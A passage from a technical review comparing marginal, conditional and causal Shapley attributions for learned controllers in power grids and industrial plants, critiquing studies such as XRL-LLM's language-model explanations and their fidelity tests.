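- Causal: v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The marginal version takes the missing readings from any past state, whether or not they fit the known ones, and KernelSHAP normally works this way. The conditional version takes them only from past states in which the known readings had their current values. In the causal version, "do" means that someone sets the known quantities to their current values, which changes a missing quantity only if a known one affects it.

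In the two-sensor example, suppose both sensors averaged 1.00 over past operation. The average output is then 0 when neither reading is known, and the output is 70 when the first reading is known. The marginal and conditional definitions disagree only when the second sensor is known to read 0.93 and the first reading is missing. The marginal definition fills in the first reading from any past state, which gives an average output of 0. The conditional definition uses only past states in which the second sensor read 0.93. The first sensor also read 0.93 in all of them, so the output is 70.

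Averaging over the two orders gives marginal Shapley values of 70 for the first sensor and 0 for the second. The conditional values are ½(70 − 0) + ½(70 − 70) = 35 for each, so half the credit goes to the second sensor, which the controller never reads.

The causal values are 70 and 0, because both sensors respond to the true voltage and neither affects the other. Causal values differ from marginal values when one measured quantity affects another. Suppose the two readings come from a substation and a bus further down the line, and the controller uses only the bus reading. The substation is 0.04 below normal, the bus is 0.07 below normal, and any change at the substation normally reaches the bus in full. Setting the substation to 0.96 also lowers the bus to 0.96, which gives an output of 40. The causal Shapley values are then 20 for the substation and 50 for the bus.

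| Example | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sensors (first, second) | 70, 0 | 35, 35 | 70, 0 |
| Line (substation, bus) | 0, 70 | 20, 50 | 20, 50 |

### The argument over which to use

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for marginal values in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a quantity in the world from the number a program receives as its input. An engineer who learns that the second sensor reads 0.93 also learns something about the first sensor, but typing 0.93 into the program's second input does not change its first input. Because an explanation of the program should describe the effect of changing its inputs, they regard marginal values as the correct way to remove a reading, whereas Lundberg and Lee had offered them as an approximation to conditional values. Some papers call marginal values "interventional"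 because they describe the effect of setting an input directly.

This argument is particularly strong for controllers, because a failed sensor can report 1.00 while its twin reports 0.93. Scores that split the credit equally are unsuitable for an engineer who wants to know which sensor failure would change the action.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, adds a criticism of conditional values. With two features, they equal the average of the values under two causal assumptions, that the first feature drives the second and that the second drives the first. For the duplicate sensors, the first assumption gives 70 and 0 and the second gives 0 and 70, which average to 35 and 35. Both assumptions are false because neither sensor drives the other. Rozenfeld accepts that marginal values can involve physically impossible combinations but considers this a practical problem that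 engineers can at least partly fix.

Frye and colleagues think it is much more serious. The marginal values for the second controller above are −280 and 350, although it acts exactly like the first in every state that occurs. An operator would see large opposing scores that come entirely from states in which the sensors disagree. The conditional values are 35 and 35 for both controllers, because the calculation uses only possible states.

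Another test compared marginal and conditional explanations on an outlier detector with 20 inputs. In normal data, all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden quantity that was either 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five readings followed the opposite value, so a correct explanation had to give those five the highest scores. The marginal explanations were wrong for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional explanations had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

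This resembles finding a group of faulty sensors, so it is relevant to plants, but the detector's only task was to detect broken correlations, and marginal sampling itself breaks correlations. Janzing and colleagues' experiments have the opposite bias, in favour of marginal sampling. They used linear models and took each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean as the right answer, which for such models is exactly the marginal Shapley value. Neither set of experiments can therefore settle which definition is right.

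Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, mainly use the conditional version, as FastSVERL does. They argue that a policy's response to an invalid state has no clear meaning. They also point out that a neural network usually relies on every input to some degree, so the guarantee of a zero score for an unused feature rarely matters in practice. But in one of their examples, the conditional version gives credit to an unused feature. A self-driving car follows the arrows on road signs that also show the distance to its destination. On its route, either the arrow or the distance is enough to predict the turn, so each scores 0.25.

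Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object to both marginal and conditional values. Marginal values include only a feature's direct effect on the output, so a root cause that acts through other readings gets no credit, like the substation in the table. Conditional values depend only on correlations, so they are the same whichever feature causes the other. In the paper's main example, a model predicted bicycle hire on two days at about 13 °C, one in October and one in December. The marginal scores were nearly the same for both days, but the causal scores also credited the season, since 13 °C is mild for December.

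The three versions measure different things. Marginal values show which inputs the program responds to, which helps in debugging a controller or judging the effect of a bad sensor. Conditional values show which readings carry the information needed to predict the action. Causal values come closest to showing operators what in the plant led to the action, but only if the causal structure is right. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the choice of version changes the scores substantially, yet an operator who receives a bar chart labelled "SHAP" usually can't tell which version produced it.

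### A robot arm and a lever

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared the two kinds of values on a physical controller. A robot arm had to move a lever from one angle to another. Its policy received eight numbers: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. The policy had four outputs, one for each joint and one for the gripper.

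They trained the policy in two simulators and ran it on the real arm for 15 episodes. From these they chose three moments, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever, and calculated KernelSHAP scores and causal scores for all four outputs at each. The causal method needed an order of causes. They put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's current angle.

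KernelSHAP generally attributed more to the distances, and the causal method attributed more to the joint angles. While the arm was pulling the lever, the two distances made up more than half the total size of the KernelSHAP scores for three of the four outputs.

When the base of the lever is fixed, the joint angles determine how far the gripper is from it. KernelSHAP changes the distances while keeping the joint angles the same, which the real arm cannot do, and credits the distances with their whole direct effect. The causal method lets a change in the joint angles change the distances too, and so gives part of that credit to the joints.

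Remman and colleagues prefer the causal scores because they better match the intuition that the policy needs the joints' positions to move them. But in the grasping event, the causal method gave the lever's current angle the lowest scores overall. Remman and colleagues call this curious, since grasping the lever requires information about where it is, and they suspect that the method assigned some of the angle's importance to features earlier in the order.

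The software also required false assumptions. It needed a place in the order for the target angle, although that angle affects none of the other features, and it treated the joint angles as a cause of the gripper opening. The target angle scored about the same under both methods, so its place in the order probably did little harm. The study shows that the choice of method can change which readings rank highest on a real machine. It can't establish that the causal ranking is more accurate, because it covered only three events and had no independent measure of the right answer.

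### Grouping related sensors

The simplest remedy is to score related readings as a group. The calculation either keeps or replaces all the readings in a group together, as *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) does with groups of features in video models. The two duplicate sensors score 70 as a group under every definition, and so do the second controller's two sensors, whose separate marginal scores were −280 and 350.

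Grouping also reduces the computation. If an engineer sorts the voltage controller's 37 features into eight groups, calculating the exact Shapley values takes only 256 runs for each baseline state.

Grouping inputs loses detail, because operators can't trace a score for "voltages on the eastern feeder" to bus 17. Constraints between groups also remain. For example, a capacitor bank affects voltages in several groups, and two neighbouring feeders share a substation. In a connected grid, removing every constraint between groups requires putting all the readings in one group, whose score is just the total change in output.

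### Sampling only feasible states

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keep the separate features but discard the impossible states. Blöbaum and Minorics had earlier argued for marginal values with Janzing. Their method, ManifoldShap, defines

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X is feasible ]

In the simplest case, the engineer generates mixed states the same way as for marginal values, discards those that a trained classifier judges infeasible, and averages the controller's output over the rest.

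One test of ManifoldShap used a function that took two inputs with a correlation of 0.85 but depended only on the first. ManifoldShap wrongly ranked the second input higher for 4% of 500 points, while conditional values did so for more than 30% and marginal values for none. A second test changed the function only in the region that holds the rarest 0.1% of the data. Marginal values then ranked the second input higher for more than half the points, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

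The result depends on how strictly the engineer defines "feasible". If the duplicate sensors have to agree almost exactly, every feasible state with V₂ = 0.93 also has V₁ close to 0.93, and the scores return to about 35 and 35. If the sensors may differ widely, the scores approach 70 and 0. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower region protects the scores from odd behaviour in impossible states but makes them less accurate as a measure of what each input does. When readings are tightly linked, this remedy therefore brings back the dispute between marginal and conditional values.

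Rejecting infeasible mixtures can also waste most of the computing time, because with 33 linked voltages nearly every random mixture would be infeasible. Frye and colleagues avoid the rejections by training a model to estimate conditional values directly. One version generates plausible values for the missing readings, and another predicts the controller's output from the known readings, as the first network in FastSVERL does. The second version was more accurate on all four of their datasets and needed about a tenth as many model runs, but an engineer has to retrain it for every new controller. Both versions learn from past data, so they are likely to be least reliable in rare emergencies.

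### Passing a change through a simulator

A simulator can produce feasible states directly, so none have to be rejected. The engineer changes a physical cause, such as a load or a tap position, solves the power-flow equations and gives the controller the complete new set of readings. At least one fidelity test for grid controllers re-solves the power flow in the same way. In the substation example, suppose the substation causes part of the voltage drop and a heavy local load causes the rest. Restoring the substation voltage lowers the output by 40 and removing the excess load lowers it by the other 30, so the scores are 40 and 30.

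These scores are for causes rather than readings, and operators often want to know the causes. Some related methods look for useful changes instead of computing scores. When a simplified grid model has no solution within its limits, *Restoring Feasibility in Power Grid Optimization* (2025) searches for small changes in the power at each bus that would restore one. Chowdhury and Li also cite a method by Fritz and Bukhsh that finds the smallest input changes that would alter how much each generator produces. Both methods change quantities that can vary in the grid, and the equations determine the rest.

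Using a simulator requires at least one physical calculation for every run of the controller, and any error in the simulator carries over into the scores. The Darmstadt policy performed worse outside simulation, which shows that such errors can be large.

Causal Shapley values can be computed without a full simulator. The method of Heskes and colleagues requires a rough causal order, past data, and a judgement about whether the features in each linked group affect each other or share a hidden cause. Mistakes in the order can still change the scores. In one of their examples, which uses a variant that credits root causes first, adding a causal link of zero strength changed the scores of two equally important inputs from ¼ each to 0 and ½.

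*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) aims to make causal values practical to estimate. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) intervenes on the links between features instead of the features themselves. This second method is designed for graphs without loops, but a controller creates a loop because its action changes the voltages that determine its next action. Engineers can remove the loop by giving each time step its own copy of every reading, but the graph then grows with every step.

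Simulated changes also leave out sensor faults unless the engineer adds them. A power-flow solution never gives conflicting readings for two sensors at the same bus, so an operator who suspects that one has failed would learn more from the marginal values.

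## Power grids: load shedding, line overloads and voltage

After a serious fault, the voltage in part of a grid can keep falling until the area blacks out. Load shedding stops the fall by disconnecting some customers. It usually follows a fixed rule, such as disconnecting a set block of customers once the voltage has stayed below a threshold for a set time. In *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021) argue that fixed rules cannot adapt to changing conditions, and train a controller that can. Load shedding has to happen within seconds, so an operator can only read an explanation of the controller's decision afterwards.

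Operators usually have more time to respond to an overloaded line. A line's load ratio is the power it carries divided by the most it can safely carry. If the ratio stays above 1, protective equipment disconnects the line and its power moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. Operators can raise one generator's output and lower another's, or change the connections inside a substation so that the power takes another route.

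Voltage control is more routine. Capacitor banks, tap changers and solar inverters keep the voltage within limits, and a single poor decision usually does little harm.

### Load shedding

Ke Zhang and colleagues applied SHAP to a learned emergency controller in a 2020 conference paper (cited by Beechey and Şimşek). *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the journal article that followed, used DeepSHAP to find which grid readings most influenced the emergency actions.

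Jadhav and colleagues credit the 2022 article with pioneering this use of DeepSHAP. They object that it left operators with a list of numbers to interpret for themselves, and that Zhang and colleagues did not check the scores against a physical simulation. I expect the missing check to matter more to anyone investigating a blackout, who needs to know whether the scores describe what the controller computed.

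Several of the same researchers also tried an alternative to scores. *Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Dai, Chen and colleagues, extracts a decision tree from an emergency controller. Each branch of an oblique tree tests a weighted sum of readings, for example whether 0.6 times one voltage plus 0.4 times another is below 0.95. An engineer can follow these branches without attribution if the tree replaces the network, but if the network stays in charge and the tree only explains it, the engineer also needs to know how closely the tree matches the network.

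### Overloaded lines

Li, Liu and colleagues, most of whom work for the State Grid company in Hubei, China, trained a controller to relieve overloads on a simulated grid (*Data-driven active corrective control in power systems*, 2024). The grid has 36 substations, 59 lines, 22 generators and 37 loads. The controller receives 354 numbers, two for each generator, load and line end, and chooses among 153 actions. One action is to do nothing, and the others adjust generators by 1.4 to 10.5 MW while keeping the total output the same.

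One study used DeepSHAP to explain a grid controller's decisions in two scenarios. In the first, a fault overloaded line 25. That line got the highest score, followed by line 24, which was at 90% of its limit. Generator 16, which was on standby, counted against the chosen action. In the second scenario, the high scores went to line 13, which was overloaded, and line 11, which was at 97% of its limit. Generator 19, which was already at its maximum of 400 MW, also ranked high.

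These scores are plausible, but an operator would already know that line 25 was overloaded. It is harder to tell why the controller adjusted these generators and not others, and scores for the chosen action alone do not explain that. Li and colleagues point out that the reward penalises overloaded and heavily loaded lines, so the high scores for those lines mostly suggest that the training worked as intended.

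Li and colleagues tested how fast their method is and how closely it agrees with ordinary SHAP. SHAP took 11,592 seconds and DeepSHAP took 23, which they describe as a 504-fold gain. But the SHAP run covered 300 states and all 153 actions, while the DeepSHAP run covered 50 states and only the best action in each. The SHAP run therefore had 918 times as many state-action pairs to explain, and that difference alone could account for the gain.

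Selecting the states also changed the baseline, because the method compares each state with the others in the sample. The selection kept all 36 faults but cut the total from 300 states to 50, which raised the share of faults from 12% to 72%. The scores therefore mainly describe how one fault differs from other faults, whereas an operator would probably want to know how it differs from normal operation.

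Across 100 randomly chosen states, DeepSHAP's top five features overlapped with SHAP's by 82.4% on average and by 40% in the worst case. This comparison measures agreement between two approximations, which could both misdescribe the controller in the same way. Li and colleagues did not lower the load on line 25 to see whether the controller would have acted differently. They conclude that the explanations improve operators' trust, but no operators took part in the study.

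Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) show in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* that two controllers can often choose the same action while relying on different readings. They trained a neural network to relieve overloads on a simulated 14-bus grid by switching connections inside substations, then trained a decision tree with 100 leaves to copy it. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of the test states. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the network.

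To compare the two, they used permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among many states and measures how much worse the model does. The network relied mainly on the load ratios of the lines. The tree relied mainly on the existing connections inside the substations, and its most important feature was the busbar to which one particular element was connected. (A busbar is a conductor that joins several lines or machines.)

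An operator who read the tree as an explanation of the network would therefore get the wrong reasons for many correct predictions. The agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because one branch near the top of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and predicts a single action. Shuffling is also less reliable here because switching a connection changes the load ratios, so the two groups of features carry some of the same information. Dmitruka and Freivalds advise caution when features are correlated.

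The difference no longer matters if engineers install the tree itself, because its branches are then the actual reasons for the control actions. But Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that rules based on connections may fail when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions. In one scenario, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

### Voltage: how XRL-LLM produces an explanation

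In XRL-LLM, the voltage study with 33 buses, 37 inputs and nine actions, Jadhav and colleagues went further than the earlier work on both points they had criticised. They turned the scores into sentences and tested them in a power-flow simulation.

Over 50 test episodes, the controller reduced the average number of buses below the voltage limit from 10.7 to 0.9. Under critical load, about a third above normal, the number fell from 22.6 to 3.2. Some buses were too far from any capacitor bank or tap changer to recover fully.

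For each action, KernelSHAP estimates the scores from 80 sampled subsets of the features. A randomly acting controller visited 50 states, and a clustering algorithm condensed them into 15 averages that serve as the baseline. Explaining one action therefore takes about 1,200 runs (80 × 15) of the controller being explained.

That is very few samples for 37 features. Requiring the scores to add up to the right total leaves 36 free coefficients, so the regression has little more than two subsets for each. Jadhav and colleagues give no figures for how much the scores vary between runs. The network is small enough that many more subsets could easily be run.

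The language model, GPT-4o-mini, then receives all bus voltages with any violations marked, the chosen action in words, the three features with the largest scores, and background knowledge about the network. From these it writes a short text that describes the situation, justifies the action, predicts its effect and names buses to watch.

### Does the action change?

The test of the scores works on the load at a bus, because overwriting a single voltage would create an impossible state.

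1. Take the bus whose voltage has the largest score.
2. Change the load at that bus in the simulator so that its voltage moves towards 1.00.
3. Solve the power-flow equations again, which gives new voltages at all 33 buses.
4. Give the controller the new state and see whether it chooses a different action.

Jadhav and colleagues count a changed action, or flip, as evidence that the score was faithful. They repeat the test for the features with the second and third largest scores. They also measure how well the order of the scores matches that of the observed effects. The table gives the results they state, and a dash marks a value they show only in a chart.

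| Load (relative to normal) | Flip rate, top three features | Flip rate, top feature | Match in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (0.8) | 0.52 | – | 0.86 |
| Normal (1.0) | between 0.52 and 0.81 | – | 0.86 |
| Heavy (1.2) | between 0.52 and 0.81 | 0.89 | – |
| Critical (1.35) | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| All levels | 0.66 | – | – |

The abstract gives only the 0.81 figure, but under light load, changing one of the top three features left the action unchanged almost half the time.

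Jadhav and colleagues define the rate for the top three features in one place as the share of scenarios in which changing any of the three flips the action, and in another as an average over the three. The reported rate is lower than the rate for the top feature alone, which is possible only under the second definition. If the rate is an average, changing the second or third feature flipped the action nearly 80% of the time under critical load, almost as often as changing the first.

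Jadhav and colleagues don't report how often changing the load at low-scored buses flipped the action, although this is the most important comparison. If changing the load at any bus flipped the action 80% of the time, a flip rate of 0.81 would show only that the controller is sensitive to load.

This is physically plausible because less load at bus 17 means less current in every line section between that bus and the substation, which raises all the voltages along the way. In a rough calculation with the standard network's line data, removing the entire load at bus 17 raises its voltage by about 0.01 and the voltage at bus 16 by nearly as much. Many of the controller's readings therefore change at once, and a flip cannot show which of them mattered. Raising the voltage at bus 17 from 0.93 to 1.00 would require cutting its load by several times its size, so the bus would have to feed power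 into the grid.

Jadhav and colleagues compared attribution methods by running the same test on features chosen by LIME and by gradients, which is the closest thing to an experimental control.

| Method | Flip rate, all loads | Flip rate, critical load | Grade of the text (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.74 | 4.08 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.67 | 3.96 |
| Gradient | 0.46 | 0.50 | 3.72 |

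KernelSHAP does better than the other two methods, which is some evidence that the buses it scores highly are influential. But even the gradient, which Jadhav and colleagues call the noisiest method, flipped the action half the time under critical load. KernelSHAP's flip rate under critical load is 0.74 in this comparison and 0.81 in the main test, and Jadhav and colleagues do not explain the difference.

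Small samples could be part of the reason. If the test used the same 30 scenarios as the grading of the texts, each load level had only seven or eight. Six flips in seven scenarios would give the rate of 0.86, and that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%.

The published version of the study, in *Energies*, has the same main results as the preprint. In its abstract, Jadhav and colleagues add that attributions are most reliable when the stakes are highest, because the flip rate rises with load. A simpler explanation is that voltages are further from 1.00 when the grid is under more stress, so moving one towards normal takes a larger change in load. Larger changes should flip more actions whether or not the scores are any good. Testing low-scored buses at each load level would help distinguish the two explanations.

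The test also has no obvious way to handle four of the 37 features, the positions of the capacitor banks and tap changers, because changing the load at a bus does not reverse a switching operation.

### Who graded the explanations

A language model graded the texts from 1 to 5 on four qualities. It compared them in 30 scenarios with a bare list of the three scores and with a template that inserts the same scores into fixed sentences.

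| Quality | Raw scores | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.82 | 3.32 | 4.12 |
| Actionability | 1.64 | 2.35 | 4.29 |
| Completeness | 2.24 | 2.83 | 4.17 |
| Conciseness | 3.15 | 3.86 | 3.96 |
| Overall | 2.46 | 3.09 | 4.13 |

GPT-4o-mini graded the texts and, according to the description of the method, also wrote them, though the description of the later experiments names GPT-4 as the usual writer. The grader was not told which format it was reading, but a model may well give higher scores to its own style of writing. No operator read any of the explanations. Jadhav and colleagues defend the automatic grading by citing a correlation of about 0.51 with human judgements, but that figure comes from summaries of text, which are very different from explanations of a power grid.

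The setup of the comparison also favours the language model. The model received the voltage limits, the network layout and the details of each device, and was instructed to justify the action and predict its effect. The grader then rewarded texts that did both, so a list of three scores could hardly earn a high mark for actionability.

Further experiments suggest that the background knowledge affects the grade much more than the scores do. In 15 critical-load scenarios, the texts averaged 2.80 without background and 4.23 with all of it. Device details helped most, raising the average to 3.40 on their own. Replacing KernelSHAP with gradients lowered the grade only from 4.08 to 3.72, though the flip rate fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

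The number of feature scores given to the language model had a moderate effect on the grade. Three features gave the best grade, 4.15, compared with 3.51 for one and 3.57 for ten. Jadhav and colleagues suspect that with ten, the language model invents connections between readings that barely matter. They did not test it without scores. Since it already receives every voltage and the chosen action, it could probably write a convincing text without them, but that text would explain nothing about the controller.

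Grades also varied with the language model. GPT-4 averaged 4.12, while the small open model Llama-3-8B averaged 3.33, still above the template's 3.09. More randomness in the writing lowered the grade from 4.07 to 3.52 and made repeated explanations of the same scenario less consistent.

### Bus 17 and bus 24

One of the study's examples shows how a fluent explanation can be wrong. Jadhav and colleagues write that bus 24 is downstream of bus 17, and that this information lets the language model explain why a capacitor bank at bus 24 helps. In a sample text, the model attributes low voltage at bus 17 to heavy load on the "downstream lateral branch" and recommends switching on the bank at bus 24.

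The standard 33-bus network, which Baran and Wu introduced in 1989, has a different layout. With the substation as bus 0, the main line runs from bus 0 to bus 17, which has nothing downstream. Bus 24 is at the end of a separate branch that leaves the main line at bus 2. It is still on that branch in papers that number the buses from 1.

The two buses share only the first two line sections from the substation, so the bank at bus 24 has little effect on the voltage at bus 17. The standard line data and the approximate voltage-drop formula show that a bank supplying 0.6 megavars of reactive power at bus 24 raises the voltage at bus 17 by about 0.001. The same bank at bus 12, which is on the main line, raises it by about 0.02, which would bring a reading of 0.93 back to the legal minimum of 0.95.

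An operator who trusted the text would wait for a recovery that would not happen. A grader that used the same mistaken description of the network would not detect the error, and the texts still averaged 4.12 for accuracy. The template would not have produced this error, because it only restates the reading and the limit.

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) extends automatic written explanations to energy systems more generally. Bui also worked on XRL-LLM.

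### Measured weather and estimated voltages

Nejati Amiri and Guéniat (2026), in *Explainable deep reinforcement learning for resilient and battery-aware microgrid control*, tested a controller on a simulated microgrid (a small local grid that can run on its own) for a coastal village near Kothapatnam in India. The simulation used measured demand data and the weather of Cyclone Laila in May 2010. Every hour, the controller decides how to charge or discharge a battery and how to divide the available power among essential, business and agricultural users.

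The controller receives six quantities for the current hour and each of the previous four, for a total of 30 inputs. The quantities are the battery's charge, the three loads, the renewable generation and the net energy, which is generation minus the three loads. If generation is 60 kW and the loads total 40 kW, net energy must be 20 kW. But KernelSHAP can replace the 20 with a past value of −10 and keep everything else the same, which gives the controller an inconsistent set of inputs.

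Net energy and renewable generation had the largest scores for charging. But net energy is derived from four other inputs, so, as with duplicate sensors, the split of credit among them depends on which ones the network uses, unless an engineer scores all five as a group.

Nejati Amiri and Guéniat compared KernelSHAP scores over 5,000 states with LIME explanations for three particular hours. They take the agreement as a sign that the explanations are robust. But both methods change the inputs without keeping the sum consistent, so they could make the same error. The study did not test fidelity or involve operators.

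In the load-sharing results, business demand scored highly for the power allocated to all three groups. Nejati Amiri and Guéniat suggest that the controller has learned to handle the essential loads and now concentrates on business users, and that agricultural demand has little influence because it has the lowest priority. Given that priority, one would expect agriculture to lose power first.

In the test with uncertain weather, the controller withheld 36.0 kWh from business users and only 1.6 kWh from agricultural users. A conventional optimiser on the same task withheld 0.8 kWh from business and 15.4 kWh from agriculture. A high attribution score for business demand means that the controller responds to that demand, not that it serves it well.

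The controller outputs one number for each of the three groups, then converts these numbers into shares that add up to 100%. Nejati Amiri and Guéniat calculated their scores for the numbers before this conversion, which makes the scores even harder to interpret. A feature with high scores for all three groups may have little effect on who gets power.

*Multi-Timescale Voltage Control Method Using Limited Measurable Information with Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Matsushima, Aoki and colleagues, 2025) describes a voltage controller for regional grids where only the substations have sensors. The team, from Nagoya Institute of Technology and the Japanese utility Chubu Electric, trained one network to estimate the voltage everywhere else from the substation readings. A second network uses these estimates to set tap changers and the reactive power from solar installations. The team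 used SHAP to explain the second network, some of whose inputs are estimates rather than measurements.

A high score for the voltage at some point on this grid refers to the first network's estimate. If that estimate is wrong, the score can still correctly describe how the second network used it, and an operator has no sensor at that point to check. An engineer could calculate scores for both networks together, which would trace the action back to the substation readings. Those scores would be less specific about location, but they would refer to actual measurements. Matsushima and colleagues tested the method in simulation.

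### What European grid operators have tried

According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the EU project AI4Power is based on the premise that planners and operators are reluctant to use methods they cannot fully understand or trust. Several European projects are therefore building explanations into control room tools.

AI4REALNET is probably the largest effort involving grid operators. Its partners include the French and Dutch grid operators, RTE and TenneT, along with universities and research institutes (AI4REALNET, 2026). One of its products is an assistant called AINETUS, which Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes as combining learned controllers, fast power-flow calculations and uncertainty estimates. LF Energy, the open-source organisation that hosts AINETUS, promises operators explainable recommendations for relieving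 congestion by switching connections or adjusting generators.

The project has also prepared a plan to test whether such a tool helps operators. According to CORDIS, the plan includes 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, including simulated failures and cyberattacks, and procedures for measuring operators' trust and workload. The simulation studies lack this kind of evidence about operators, and the plan comes much closer to providing it than another automatic score would.

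Showing what an optimiser such as TenneT's GridOptions would do under different conditions may explain its choices more naturally than a list of scores. Moaidi and Bessa's *Understanding OPF Redispatch Actions through LLM-Assisted Counterfactual Analysis* takes this approach to optimal power flow, a calculation that finds the best generator settings within the grid's limits. An operator might ask whether a generator would still have to change its output if a certain line could carry 50 MW more. An engineer can answer by rerunning the optimiser with the higher limit, and the answer comes from a state that the grid could reach.

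## Industrial processes: compressors, grinding rolls and cooling

Controllers in factories and mines often have fewer inputs than those in power grids, and engineers know roughly how each input should affect the action. When the pressure in a compressed-air tank falls, the compressors should work harder. When a mine needs a coarser product, its grinding rolls can press with less force. Studies of these plants mainly check the attribution scores against this knowledge.

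### A compressed-air station

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for the compressed-air supply of a tool factory. The station has three 30 kW compressors. One runs at a fixed speed, so it can only be on or off, and the other two can vary their speed. The tanks and pipes hold about 5 cubic metres of air. The researchers recorded pressure, airflow and power use every five seconds for about two weeks and built a simulator from the data.

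The controller receives the tank pressure, the current level of each compressor, and a forecast of air demand for the next one, three or five steps, each five seconds long. With three forecast steps, it receives seven features. It outputs a setpoint for each compressor. The reward subtracts the cost of electricity, a penalty for pressure above a reference value and a penalty for switching the fixed-speed compressor too often. The published formula has no penalty for low pressure, so a controller that never ran a compressor would earn the best possible reward. Training presumably discouraged this somehow, but a reader can't trace the controller's response to low pressure back to the published reward.

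On one representative day of recorded demand, the controller used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing control system. It kept the pressure lower than that system did and stayed below the upper limit of 8 bar. The controller did not run the real compressors, and Bezold and colleagues leave longer comparisons to later work.

One of the three methods used to examine the controller was an input sweep, which fixes the pressure and raises the forecast demand step by step. The compressors' output rose with demand and was higher at lower pressures. The curve was smooth with a single compressor, but with three it jumped each time another machine started. An engineer can read such a curve without any theory of attribution. However, the test used five pressures from 7.9 to 8.3 bar, and the limit is 8 bar, so four of the five curves describe a tank at or above its limit and show little about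 ordinary operation.

They also averaged the absolute gradients over 800 random states. Pressure ranked first in every setup. With three compressors, the forecast for the next five seconds ranked second, and the compressor levels had little influence.

The SHAP analysis covered 120 states, with 1,024 others as the baseline, and had three levels of detail. Pressure again ranked first on average over all states, usually followed by the first forecast. Scatter plots of each feature's score against its value were close to a straight line for pressure and the first forecast, with low pressure and high expected demand pushing the output up. The third level was charts of nine single cases, which combined minimum, normal and maximum pressure with forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% of demand. The pressure reading had a large positive score at minimum pressure and a large negative one at maximum pressure.

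The scatter plots and single cases are more useful than the averages because they show the direction of a feature's effect. The plots also show that the fixed-speed compressor's level tended to have a negative score when the machine was off, which is hard to explain. Bezold and colleagues cautiously suggest that even the compressor's minimum output may exceed a low demand.

They also followed the scores over time in two scripted sequences, one with varying demand at constant pressure and one with varying pressure at constant demand. The forecast scores rose and fell with demand, and the pressure scores grew mainly while the pressure was changing. In a real tank, running the compressors harder raises the pressure, but in these sequences the pressure follows the script whatever the controller does. The sequences are therefore not closed-loop, although Bezold and colleagues call them closed-loop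 trajectories.

### Where SHAP and the gradients disagreed

With three compressors and three forecast steps, SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 above the first forecast, while the gradients ranked the forecast above all the compressor levels.

One possible reason is that the demand forecasts for 5, 10 and 15 seconds ahead are usually almost the same, so the network can rely partly on each and each receives only part of the attribution. Scoring the three as a group would show whether expected demand matters less than compressor 1. Another possible reason is that a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while SHAP replaces a compressor's level with a completely different one.

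The units also affect the ranking. The pressure feature ranges from about −0.3 to 0.3 and the forecasts range from 0 to 1, so comparing gradients without rescaling favours pressure by a factor of about 1.7. This may partly explain why pressure was further ahead in the gradients than in the SHAP scores.

SHAP has a similar weakness here because Bezold and colleagues generated the states at random, apparently without using the factory records. When the output responds almost linearly to a feature, the feature's average absolute score is proportional to its sampled range. If the real pressure stayed within a third of the sampled range, its average score in operation would be about a third as large. The finding that pressure dominates therefore depends partly on how widely they varied it.

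Bezold and colleagues also calculated scores for a controller trained for only five iterations in the same setup. The level of compressor 1 now ranked first, above pressure and the first forecast. They call this ranking incorrect and conclude that attributions are meaningful only once a controller has learned plausible behaviour.

However, a poorly trained controller may really depend on the level of compressor 1. In that case the scores are correct, and they give an engineer a good reason not to install the controller. Dismissing implausible scores as a symptom of poor training also means no result could count against the attribution method. SHAP ranked compressor 1 above the first forecast even in the fully trained controller for this setup.

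### Summed outputs and an unscored memory

Bezold and colleagues explain the sum of the three setpoints. This works for questions about total air production, which determines the pressure, but opposite effects on the individual setpoints cancel in the sum. A reading that shifts work from one compressor to another can therefore score zero, even though it determined which machine runs.

The low scores for compressor levels therefore can't show that these readings play a secondary role. Bezold and colleagues leave open whether the levels matter little or the controller prioritizes pressure and demand. Scoring each compressor separately would help settle this without extra runs, because every run already produces all three setpoints. The individual scores are also not all small. Most lie between −1 and 1, and a score of 1 on the stated scale equals a compressor's full output.

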